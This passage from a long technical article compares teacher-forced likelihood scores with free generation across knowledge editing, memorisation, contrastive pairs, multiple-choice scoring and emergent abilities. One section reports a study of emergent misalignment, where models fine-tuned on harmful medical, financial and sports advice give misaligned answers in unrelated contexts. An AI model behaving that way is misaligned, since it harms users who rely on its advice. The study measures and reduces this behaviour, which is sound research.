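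Including the end-of-response token in the teacher-forced score removes this leak, because a model that is about to write "Wilhelm" again gives that token a low probability. Switching to free generation doesn't remove it if the evaluator still cuts the output at the reference length. In the table, the scores in the second and third rows of each sequence come from free generation and still hide most or much of the problem.

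### What editing researchers did next

*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) compares three ways of scoring the same editors. The first is token accuracy. The second counts an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher sequence probability than the old one. The third counts it as successful if the new answer appears anywhere in 20 tokens the model generates. The three scores mostly ranked the editors the same way, but they disagreed about MEMIT on CounterFact with GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. Of four editors, MEMIT came first on the probability comparison (86.6%), third on generated text (46.2%) and last on token accuracy (31.2%). CounterFact's developers, who also developed MEMIT, had chosen the probability comparison as the benchmark's standard score.

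Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, found a larger reversal while testing their own method, GLIME. They edited models one fact at a time through a whole dataset, then scored them with both teacher forcing and free generation. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AlphaEdit beat GLIME under teacher forcing, 98.6% to 95.8%, but in free generation it scored 20.1% against GLIME's 77.2%. On a Llama model, AlphaEdit fell from 91.2% to 60.4% between teacher forcing and free generation. GLIME also fell, from 94.8% to 41.7%, on ZsRE with the same Qwen model. The main free-generation scores use string matching, so part of each gap may come from stricter grading.

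The same problem affects tests of locality, or specificity, which check whether an edit has damaged other knowledge. Liu and colleagues (2026) made 2,000 edits with MEMIT and varied the strength of the term protecting unrelated facts by a factor of 10,000. As the protection weakened, the share of unrelated questions on which the edited and unedited models had the same top first token fell from 82.6% to 29.4%. Token accuracy on the reference answers rose slightly, from 39.4% to 42.9%, and stayed above the unedited model's 38.5%. A possible reason is that 2,000 edits with short, bare answers also taught the model to answer that way.

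Liu and colleagues therefore propose a measure that uses no reference answer. It compares the model's next-token distributions at the end of the question, before and after the edit, for instance by counting how many of the ten most probable tokens they share. The evaluator has not supplied any of the answer at that point, so none of it can leak into the predictions. The measure covers only one position, as they acknowledge, and can miss differences later in a response.

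Free generation with the original question can also miss failed edits. In an earlier paper, *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited a model to change the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but did the same after "is not". Editing the model with the negated sentence also made it complete the positive one with "English". All nine editing methods they tested failed on negated questions in all four datasets, and with every method the edited models did much worse when asked to judge the new fact true or false. They suspect that editing links a name to an answer and largely ignores the words in between.

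Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) call a related failure "surface compliance" in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*. They used three methods to edit ZsRE facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored each method in three ways.

| Model | Teacher forcing | Exact match, free generation | Language-model judge, free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 84.4% |
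| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 58.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 56.6% |

They then asked the models to choose between their original answer and the edited one. The model edited with AlphaEdit chose the edited answer 79.4% of the time, compared with 41.9% for RLEdit, 37.3% for UltraEdit and 33.7% for the unedited model. RLEdit made the model write the new answer in most cases without making it prefer that answer to the old one. The evidence comes from one dataset and models of at most 8 billion parameters.

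Free generation is still not the norm in editing research. Gu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the field had widely adopted teacher forcing in its evaluations, citing the papers that introduced all three of their editors. In September, Jung and colleagues still described existing studies as relying predominantly on it. Liu and colleagues themselves kept AlphaEdit's standard measure of success when they compared ten editors in their 2026 paper. On ZsRE, the unedited model already scored 38.1% by that measure. However, papers that examine evaluation now often report both kinds of score.

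### The case for keeping teacher-forced scores

The criticism applies mainly to averages over tokens. The sequence probability is the chance of sampling the whole answer at temperature 1, so completing "Institute of Technology" doesn't inflate it. A score that requires every token to be the model's top choice gives exactly the same result as checking whether greedy decoding produces the reference answer. Editing studies could report either score without an extra forward pass.

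The all-or-nothing version removes the inflation but has the same faults as exact match on generated text. Only 0.5% of the ZsRE facts that Llama-3-8B-Instruct knew, according to the judge, passed this version, because the model usually worded its answer differently from the reference. Gu and colleagues found the same fault in free generation, where the unedited model scored 18.1% by exact match and 34.0% according to the judge. Exact match can therefore also overstate what an edit achieved. AlphaEdit gained 60 points over the unedited model by exact match and 50 according to the judge, probably because editing also taught the model the expected wording.

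Searching for the reference anywhere in a longer output makes the opposite mistake, because it can mark a wrong answer correct. Pohl and colleagues describe a prompt about where the Italian statesman Alcide De Gasperi worked, for which the expected answer was "Rome". The model wrote that he had worked in the Italian parliament, and the program marked this correct only because a later sentence gave Rome as his birthplace. Such false positives became more common once outputs were longer than about 30 tokens. On 200 answers checked by people, string matching agreed with the human judgments 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the dataset. A judge model with 32 billion parameters did slightly better on three datasets and equally well on the fourth, but one with 7 billion agreed only 63% to 76% of the time. Replacing a teacher-forced score with a weak judge can add more error than it removes.

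An easy partial remedy is to run the same teacher-forced test on the unedited model and subtract its score from the edited model's. In Gu and colleagues' results, AlphaEdit's gain is 50 points under teacher forcing, the same as its gain according to the judge. The remedy works less well for the other two methods. RLEdit gains 48 points under teacher forcing but 25 according to the judge, and UltraEdit gains 44 and 23. Subtraction removes the points that a correct prefix gives any model, but it can't show whether an edited model would produce that prefix itself.

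## When does the score of a fixed answer fail to predict what the model writes?

Even the sequence probability, which a helpful prefix can't inflate, can be a poor predictor of what the model writes. A model that seldom writes one particular sentence may often write an equivalent one. The reference may also be so unlike the model's own writing that the scores describe contexts the model rarely reaches. Scoring a short list of options only compares them with one another, and the model might have written something that isn't on the list.

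### Probability spread over other wordings

In a 2026 study of memorised text, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 1 13B the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and computed the probability that it would continue exactly as the book does. With top-k sampling (*k* = 40), the probability was 0.143. The greedy continuation differed slightly from the book and had a probability of 0.148, and another near-copy had a probability of 0.067. These probabilities add up to 0.358, so a test that accepts only the exact text would miss more than half of the cases in which the model writes one of these three versions.

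To decide what counts as a near-copy, they used edit distance, the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. They allowed up to five edits in 50 tokens. The chance of writing any acceptable version is then

$$p_{\text{near}} = \sum_{v \,:\, \text{dist}(v,\,a) \leq 5} P_k(v \mid q),$$

where *a* is the reference text, *q* is the prompt and $P_k(v \mid q)$ is the product of the top-k probabilities of the tokens in *v*. One forward pass gives any single term exactly, but there are far too many terms. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from a 50-token reference in at most two places.

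An evaluator could instead sample many continuations and count the near-copies. If the chance of a near-copy is 0.01, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Estimating the chance takes more samples. Cooper and colleagues keep the threshold of 0.001 from their study of books and calculate that a reliable estimate at that level needs about 100,000 samples per passage. At that chance, 100,000 samples would contain about 100 near-copies, with a standard deviation of about 10.

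Their alternative is a form of beam search that follows the decoding scheme. The program keeps 20 partial texts at a time. At each step, it extends each text with the model's 40 most probable next tokens, which makes 800 candidates, and keeps the 20 most probable. It multiplies the top-k probabilities as it goes, so it knows the exact probability of every candidate. After the last token, it considers all 800 candidates, discards those more than five edits away from the reference, and adds up the probabilities of the rest.

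The sum is a lower bound on the probability that the model writes a near-copy, because each text in it is a near-copy with an exact probability and the search may miss others. The search takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples, since the model extends 20 texts in parallel. For the *Gatsby* passage, the search found a total probability of at least 0.716, five times that of the exact text.

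The search works because memorised text mostly follows the model's top choices. Any token that isn't the top choice has a probability of at most one half, so ten such tokens would push the product below the threshold of 0.001. A 50-token text that clears the threshold can therefore contain at most nine of them, and at most two tokens from outside the top ten. A search that follows the most probable continuations is likely to find such texts. For one passage, with Llama 2 7B, the bound was 89% of an estimate from 10,000 samples, while 20 samples contained no near-copies.

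The search can still drop a text whose opening scores worse than those of other candidates, and then the bound is too low or even zero. It is much less suited to ordinary questions. If thousands of wordings are acceptable and each is improbable, 800 candidates cover very little of the total probability. Edit distance also ignores meaning. Replacing one token can turn 1988 into 1984, and the result still counts as a near-copy.

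The table shows how much the definition of success affects the share of passages that OLMo 2 32B, an open model, reproduces. The 10,000 passages come from Wikipedia articles in its training data.

| | Exact text only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Top-k sampling, probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The rates stayed close to zero on 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after the model's training data ended, so the looser definition isn't just capturing good guesses.

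The gap can be very large for single passages. With Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages passed the threshold only when near-copies counted. In 1,289 of them, the exact text had a probability of zero because at least one of its tokens was outside the model's top 40. Across all 1,606 passages, the average probability of a near-copy was 0.086, and the highest was 0.863. In one case, the exact text and the near-copy differed only in the space after a dash. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have been trained on several editions of the book.

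An evaluator can't correct for this with a fixed multiplier, because the exact text's typical share of the total varies across models and texts. On *Gatsby*, it shrank as the Llama 2 models got larger. On Wikipedia, it rose slightly with the size of the OLMo 2 models but stayed tiny. For the smallest OLMo 2 model, it was below 0.03% in half of the extractable passages.

### When the wrong answers are the ones that vary

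Spreading probability over many wrong answers can also make a model's score too favorable, if the evaluator compares the right answer with only one of them. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. Suppose a model learns only these frequencies. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 evenly among the *N* possible forms of the error, so each form gets 0.5/*N*. When *N* is 2 or more, the model passes every comparison between the correct solution and a single error, although it writes a wrong solution half the time.

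Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with all the wrong ones that the program behind the training data could have produced. If $p_0$ is the probability of the correct solution and $p_1$ to $p_N$ are those of the wrong ones, the correct solution's share is

$$S = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + p_1 + \dots + p_N}.$$

A model that has learned only the frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many forms the error takes. In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution scored higher than the one wrong solution from the training data on 87.4% of problems. The correct solution's share of the probability was 77.6% against that one wrong solution but 59.0% against all the wrong solutions, which numbered 12 on average. When the model wrote its own solutions with greedy decoding, 52.8% were correct. This figure comes from a separate set of 500 problems, so it isn't strictly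 comparable with the others, but it is much closer to 59.0% than to 87.4%.

In a second experiment, which isolates the effect, Krestnikov raised the number of wrong rules behind the errors from one to two. A 3.5-million-parameter model's success rate in pairwise comparisons rose from 47.0% to 79.1%, while the share barely moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%. An earlier version of the paper treated the rise in the pairwise success rate as evidence about how models learn, but Krestnikov has withdrawn that claim.

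Greedy decoding has a milder version of the same weakness, because the correct solution can be the top choice with well under half the probability if the rest is split among enough errors. The summed share is also a problem in very small models, which spread probability over wrong solutions they never saw. A 3.5-million-parameter model trained on data without any errors still gave the correct solution a share of only 64.1%. The method also requires a complete list of wrong answers, which is available when a program generates the arithmetic mistakes but seldom otherwise. The standard probability comparison in knowledge editing has no such list and compares the new answer only with the old one.

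### References the model would not write

Researchers often test a skill by scoring two sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. A failure rate of 5% on such a test does not necessarily mean that the model makes this mistake in its own writing, let alone about one time in 20.

Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, checked that reading by testing machine translation systems for two faults that are very rare in their output. One was replacing German nouns with "Ding" ("thing"), as people do in casual speech. The other was hypercorrection, the use of the genitive case after prepositions that require the dative. They took German translations by people and made a corrupted copy of each, for example by changing "gegen Geschäftsschluss"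 (towards the close of business) to "gegen Ding". They also built pairs for two faults that translation systems do have, which are losing the prefix "un-" (so that "unexpectedly" becomes "expectedly") and leaving out a clause.

They tested large translation models and smaller ones trained by distillation on the large models' translations. The table shows how often each kind of model gave the correct sentence the higher score.

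| Fault in the corrupted sentence | Source of the references | Large model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ding" in place of a noun | People | 99.1% | 94.7% |
| | Machines | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Genitive in place of dative | People | 95.4% | 91.2% |
| | Machines | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Missing "un-" | People | 94.0% | 78.3% |
| | Machines | 96.7% | 93.9% |
| Missing clause | People | 75.5% | 71.3% |
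| | Machines | 87.7% | 86.3% |

The distilled models hardly ever write the wrong genitive, but when they are scored on human references they appear to favour it in about 9% of cases. Vamvas and Sennrich call this a false positive and attribute it to the distance between the references and the models' own writing. To measure that distance, they took the average log-probability per token of the translation the model would have produced itself and subtracted that of the better-scoring sentence in the pair. With human references, the difference was between 2.5 and 2.8 for the distilled models, depending on the fault, and 1.2 or 1.3 for the large models. If the logarithms are natural, a difference of 2.7 means that the tokens of the human translation are typically about a fifteenth as probable as those of the model's own.

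Human translations vary more than machine translations, and the distilled models were trained only on machine translations. Human references therefore give them unfamiliar contexts, where their ranking of two unlikely sentences poorly predicts what they generate. Exposure bias is the reverse case, in which the unfamiliar context is the model's own text.

To fix this, Vamvas and Sennrich built the pairs from machine output, translating the same English sentences with four commercial systems and corrupting those translations. The distance fell to between 0.7 and 1.1 for the distilled models and to 0.3 or 0.4 for the large ones, and most of the false positives disappeared. Genuine faults, especially missing clauses, remained visible. With human references, the distilled models had looked 16 points worse than the large ones at keeping "un-", but with machine references the gap was 3 points.

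Some of the improvement may come from easier sentences. Machine translations contain errors, so Vamvas and Sennrich mostly kept only sentences that shared the relevant words with the human translation. This cut the genitive test from 3,404 sentences to 635, and the remaining sentences are probably less ambiguous on average. They accept this bias because the models' own translations also avoid difficult constructions. The commercial systems' style also doesn't exactly match that of the tested models, so the distance is smaller but not zero.

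Human references are still the right choice when a model has to continue text it wouldn't have written, as in interactive translation, where a person may type the start of a sentence or insist on a particular term. A low score on human-written pairs then suggests that the model may not be robust to such text. The simplest way to check a claim about the model's ordinary output is to search that output for the fault.

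### Choosing from a list

A multiple-choice question seems to avoid both difficulties. The options are in the prompt, and the model only has to name one.

Lyu, Wu and Aji (*Beyond Probabilities*, 2024) compared three ways to find which option a model chooses. Letter scoring ends the prompt with "The correct answer is" and takes the letter with the highest next-token probability. Sequence scoring takes the option whose whole text has the highest probability. In the third method, the model writes a response and the evaluator identifies its choice from that. The models were Llama 1, Llama 2, Mistral 7B and related models, all from 2023.

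On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, letter scoring matched the written answer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 84.5% of questions, and sequence scoring matched it on 71.6%. For the smallest Llama 1 model, the two methods matched the written answer on 25.2% and 23.9% of questions, about what random picks among four options would give. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model had similar accuracy in writing (32.6%) and by letter scoring (31.8%), but the two methods picked the same option on only 69.3% of the questions. Accuracy sometimes differed too, as on TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions. There the large chat model wrote the right option 55.6% of the time, and letter scoring picked it 35.8% of the time.

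These results are now mostly of historical interest. A weak model that doesn't know the answer guesses in both tests, and the two guesses will often differ. Agreement was generally higher for larger models and for instruction-tuned models, and it reached 93.4% for the large chat model on a reading test. The study shows that the methods can disagree badly, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do so in current models.

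### One pronoun, two verdicts

*Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) is a later comparison that tests a narrower behaviour, whether a model refers to a person with the right pronoun. It converts three existing datasets so that each supports both kinds of test, and runs six open models with 7 billion parameters or more. One example states that Reise's pronouns are xe/xem/xyrs and that Reise was very stoic, then continues with a blank followed by "rarely showed any emotion." The scoring test fills the blank with "he", "she", "they" and "xe" in turn and takes the version with the lowest perplexity. In the generation test, the model continues from the text before the blank, and a program checks the first pronoun the model writes.

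They derive how far the two tests must diverge, assuming that the model samples at temperature 1, that each pronoun is a single token, and that a pronoun is the next thing it writes. Let *c* be the text before the blank and *r* the words after it. The scoring test picks the pronoun $p^*$ that maximises $P(p \mid c) \times P(r \mid c, p)$. The chance that the model writes a different one is

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{P(p^* \mid c)}{\sum_p P(p \mid c)}.$$

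Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "xe" a probability of 0.5, "they" 0.3 and "he" 0.2. If the scoring test picks "xe", the model passes, but it writes another pronoun half the time. The scoring test also counts the words after the blank, which the model has not written and might never write. If those words fit "they" so much better that the test picks "they", δ rises to 0.7. The formula counts any difference in pronoun as a disagreement, even when both tests record an error, as when the scoring test picks "he" and the model writes "she". This makes δ an upper limit on how often the two tests' verdicts differ.

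For real outputs they used a simpler measure. Let *m* be 1 if the model passes the scoring test on an item and 0 if it fails, and let *g* be the share of its five sampled continuations that pass. The rate of disagreement on that item is

$$d = m(1-g) + (1-m)g.$$

If a model passes the scoring test but gets three of five continuations right, the disagreement rate is 0.4, because two of the five continuations conflict with the score. Overall, scoring and generation conflicted on 20.2% of items, and on 24.2% of those with the uncommon pronoun "xe".

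Agreement between the two verdicts depended on where the sentences came from. On the dataset with the Reise example, whose templates researchers wrote, the correlation for each model and pronoun was mostly close to zero and never above 0.18. On TANGO, where Subramonian and colleagues built the templates from the models' own continuations, it was between 0.40 and 0.76. They conclude that the models would be unlikely to write the researchers' templates, which is the problem Vamvas and Sennrich found in translation. The contrast somewhat overstates the effect. On TANGO both tests use the same generated text, so some agreement is built in. On the other dataset many models passed nearly every item in one of the tests, and a correlation is hard to detect when results hardly vary.

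Some of the 20.2% conflict comes from the program that grades the generated text, not from the scoring method. Two of the researchers read 2,400 continuations and found that the program missed wrong pronouns later in the text and marked correct pronouns for other people as errors. It also passed any continuation with no pronoun, and models often repeated the person's name instead of using one. Some models wrote that a person named Elizabeth, whose stated pronouns were he/him, was a girl, an error that neither test measures.

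### Scoring options the model isn't about to write

The evaluator gets a score even when the options' probabilities sum to almost nothing. The program divides each option's probability by the total for all the options, so the results add up to one whether that total is 0.99 or a trillionth.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a type of prompt for which the score of a fixed answer almost always fails to predict what the model writes. The prompt contains a short note about a passage, along with a multiple-choice question and its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D. The model must then forecast how many of 100 readers who saw only the note would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one case, Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, gave the letter A a probability that rounded to 1 and the five numbers a combined probability of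 about 5 × 10⁻¹². When the model was free to continue, it wrote "A" and then "50" on a new line. It was answering the quoted question first, so the evaluator scored the forecast one step too early. An answer letter was the most probable token on 118 of 120 such prompts.

The resulting forecasts were no better than chance. Guo and colleagues measured them with AUC, the probability that a case the reader got right scores higher than one the reader got wrong. The average over three Qwen3 models was 0.493, where 0.5 is chance. When they began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" and scored the numbers that came next, the AUC rose to 0.615. Deleting the quoted instruction also stopped the Qwen3 models from starting with a letter, which suggests that the instruction had caused this.

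The repair improved the ranking of cases but not the forecasts themselves, which were slightly worse by squared error than always predicting 50%. The repaired score is also conditional on a forced prefix, because the evaluator writes the start of the reply.

A score can still carry information when the total probability of the candidate answers is tiny. The open tool lm-polygraph, which estimates how confident a model is, asks a model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of the word "True" as the score. Its prompt labels the choices (A) and (B), so Qwen3 models tend to begin with a letter or a label, and "True" and "False" together have almost no probability. The raw score had an AUC of 0.503 on MMLU and 0.473 on a set of trivia questions. Dividing the probability of "True" by the total for "True" and "False", at the same position, raised these to 0.660 and 0.860. The same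 kind of division had not helped with the forecasts. A low total is therefore a reason to compare the score with known outcomes, which is the only way to tell whether it still carries information.

Two smaller faults can produce similarly meaningless scores. If the prompt doesn't end in a space, some models put most of their probability on the space that comes before a number. A tokenizer can also split several options so that they begin with the same token, and scoring only that token then gives them all the same score. Guo and colleagues recommend three checks that take little compute: adding up the options' probabilities, finding the most probable token overall, and letting the model continue from that token to see what it would have written.

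### Reporting both measures

When responses are long, two options are a very small sample of what a model could write. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) ran into this problem in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, a study of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of harmful example makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports.

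In one study, researchers scored a fixed good response and a fixed bad one for each test prompt. They subtracted the good response's average log-probability per token from the bad one's, and defined the preference shift as the change in this difference after the harmful training. On the 50 prompts they used to develop their method, the average shift was 0.448 for the medical model, 0.470 for the financial model and 0.412 for the sports model. They state that this measure does not directly estimate misalignment in generated text, so they also sampled responses and had another model judge them. On 168 other prompts, the judge rated 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the responses as misaligned, respectively.

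A shift of 0.448 per token adds up over a whole response. If both responses were 100 tokens long, the odds of the bad one against the good one would rise by a factor of $e^{44.8}$, or more than 10¹⁹. The models' actual behaviour did not change on that scale. Each fixed response is one of a huge number of possible texts, and the relative probability of two of them doesn't determine how probability is divided between all the bad responses and all the good ones.

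On the nine prompts that received both tests, the trained medical, financial and sports models gave the bad and good responses nearly the same average log-probability, with differences of −0.009, 0.013 and −0.022 respectively. Yet they wrote misaligned responses 38.9%, 50.7% and 41.7% of the time. The financial model ranks first on both measures, but the other two swap places. Three models and nine prompts are too few to show whether the measures usually agree on order. Both fixed responses also came from the medical model, which may favour that model.

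Haseeb and Tahir score fixed responses when they transplant parts of one model into another, because every version then processes identical text and sampling adds no noise. To measure behaviour, they use generated responses. They report that restoring five small components of each network to their state before the harmful training reduces misalignment. In the financial model, for example, the misalignment rate fell from 50.7% to 12.5%.

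### Answers a model ranks first but never writes

Free generation can also be the less informative test. In Guo and colleagues' forecasting experiment, the number a model wrote on its own predicted readers' success less well than the score after the supplied opening. One Qwen3 model wrote 70 for 232 of 240 passages, so its answers barely distinguished one passage from another.

A stronger case comes from Gekhman and colleagues, who define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a given question, they pair every right answer with every plausible wrong answer and compute

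$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

The score can come from any method that uses the model. The methods tested were the sequence probability, its length-normalised version, the model's probability of "True" when asked whether an answer is correct, and a probe. The probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations after a question and an answer and estimates whether the answer is right. It was trained on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

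One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, scored six answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Sequence probability | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
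| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model never wrote the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 samples. The sequence probability it assigns to that answer is consistent with this, as the chain rule requires. Only the probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones.

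Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's average *K* was 40% higher than that of the best score based on the models' output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate although the model hadn't produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter rule that also required the reference to have a sequence probability below 0.01, which means fewer than ten expected appearances in 1,000 samples.

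When the researchers added the missing reference answers to the candidates and ranked them all by sequence probability, as in ordinary teacher forcing, the number of questions with a perfect ranking never rose. An answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 samples has a very low probability, so it can't outrank wrong answers that the model writes often. Supplying the answer does let the evaluator question the model about it or read the model's activations.

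Gekhman and colleagues also measured how much the hidden answers could improve accuracy. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Choosing the answer that the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and adding the reference answer whenever it was missing from the samples raised it to 32.0%. More sampling would hardly close the gap between the last two figures, because the model almost never generates the missing answers.

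Can a model know a fact it never states? Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, and to the distinction in linguistics between understanding a word and producing it. Their ranking test is more demanding than asking whether a single answer is right. A model may reject wrong answers without knowing the right one, but that alone would not rank the right answer first.

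But the evaluator supplies the candidate, and recognising an answer is usually easier than recalling it. In the Volvo example the probe gives the right answer a score of 0.465, so as a yes-or-no judge it would reject every answer on the list, even the correct one. A little of the 9% could be luck, since even a random ranking sometimes puts the right answer first. Luck could explain all of it if the model produced only about five different wrong answers per question, but 1,000 samples probably contain more. The reference answers come from a database, so their wording may differ from the model's in ways a classifier could detect.

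A user who asks about the Volvo B58 and is told "BMW" gets a wrong answer whatever the ranking, so a test of what the model tells people should mark it wrong. An evaluator who worries that a model holds information that might surface later has reason to take the probe seriously. If the fact is stored, rephrasing the question should sometimes bring it out. Gekhman and colleagues' definition covers every phrasing of a question, but they tested only one phrasing of each to save computation, so their results can't show whether rephrasing works.

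## What can teacher-forced scoring detect that sampling misses?

A single teacher-forced pass can measure the probability of a text too rare to show up in samples, because the product of the token probabilities is the chance of sampling that text at temperature 1. A text that a model writes once in a million attempts has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,000 samples, and an evaluator would need about three million samples for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Teacher-forced scoring can also distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a trillion, whereas 1,000 samples would almost certainly contain no occurrences in either case.

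Teacher-forced scoring can measure progress on a task that a model still always fails, and can find harmful behaviour that is too rare to appear in a test but likely to appear once millions of people use the model. In both cases, it gives the probability of one text the evaluator chose, while the evaluator usually cares about the probability of any correct answer or any harmful one.

### Progress before the first correct answer

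In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a typical chart, accuracy stays near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply.

Many of these jumps may come from the way researchers score answers, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose an answer has *L* tokens and a model gets each one right with probability *p*. Then

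$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L.$$

They treat errors as independent and acknowledge that this is false. The constant error rate is a bigger simplification, both here and in LeCun's formula, which has the same form. Here, *p* is the same for every token and every question. The table applies the formula to five-token answers.

| Per-token probability | Share of answers fully correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
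|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.50 |
| 0.65 | 0.12 | 1.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

The per-token probability rises by the same amount in each row, but the share of correct answers rises by 8, 21 and then 45 percentage points. The average loss per token usually falls smoothly as models grow, so a steady improvement can look like a sudden new ability in the share of correct answers.

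The argument is about thresholds, and much of the evidence for it doesn't involve teacher forcing. The study compared two scores based on generated text and two based on the probabilities of listed options.

| Metric | Computed from | Change with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (exact match) | Generated text | Abrupt |
| Token edit distance | Generated text | Smooth |
| Multiple-choice grade | Option probabilities | Abrupt |
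| Brier score | Option probabilities | Smooth |

To compare metrics on generated text, Schaeffer and colleagues had models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact match gave an abrupt curve, while counting wrong tokens in the same outputs gave a smooth one. To compare metrics on probabilities, they took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models seemed to improve suddenly by the multiple-choice grade, which is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the option probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others). More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under exact match or the multiple-choice grade.

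Their other explanation is too little test data, a problem that teacher forcing clearly handles better than sampling. A model with a per-token probability of 0.2 gets a five-token answer right about once in 3,000 attempts, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions. When the researchers generated more test questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance. A teacher-forced pass could have measured a probability as small as 1 in 3,000 without the extra questions.

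### Objections to the smooth curves

Wei and colleagues had already tried scores that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, on three BIG-Bench tasks, and the jumps remained. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that these scores can also change abruptly. The usual form of BLEU gives zero to a three-word answer that exactly matches the reference, because the answer contains no run of four words.

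Other critics say that the smooth scores measure the wrong thing. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. An answer of 2724 differs from the correct one by one token but is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that edit distance correlated poorly with exact match on a word-unscrambling task, so a precise forecast of edit distance would do little to predict how many words a larger model will unscramble.

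Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, make a similar objection to the Brier score. A model that always puts all its probability on option A of four has learned nothing about the questions, and neither has one that always gives each option 25%. If the correct options are spread evenly, the first model's average Brier score is 1.5 and the second's is 0.75, where lower is better. A model's score can therefore improve smoothly as it becomes less confident, before it can tell right options from wrong ones. They also report that performance on some tasks starts to improve only after the training loss falls below a certain level, even with continuous scores.

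*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tests teacher-forced scores most directly. It compared models trained to do addition from different random starting points, using problems of unfamiliar length. Each model's score was its largest loss on any single answer token, with the correct tokens before it as context. A largest loss below 0.69 nats would mean that every token has a probability above one half, so greedy decoding would write the correct answer. The models fell into separate clusters even though this score is continuous, so exact match can't be the only cause of the gap between them.

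Evidence from a Korean reasoning benchmark supports the original argument. In *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025), scores across 19 models stayed near zero until training used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, then rose suddenly. The last step of one type of problem was a simple division, which would not normally be considered an emergent ability, so the study suggests that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps.

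Both explanations can be right for different tasks, and Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't rule out real emergent abilities. People who ask a model for a sum need every digit to be right, so the exact-match curve describes what they get, even if a smoother curve would have given more warning of the improvement.

### Forecasting benchmark results from likelihoods

If the probability of a correct answer rises steadily long before a model writes one, developers could use that probability to forecast how a larger model will perform. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), developers usually make this forecast in two stages. They first estimate how training compute affects a score such as the average log-probability of the correct answer, then how that score affects accuracy.

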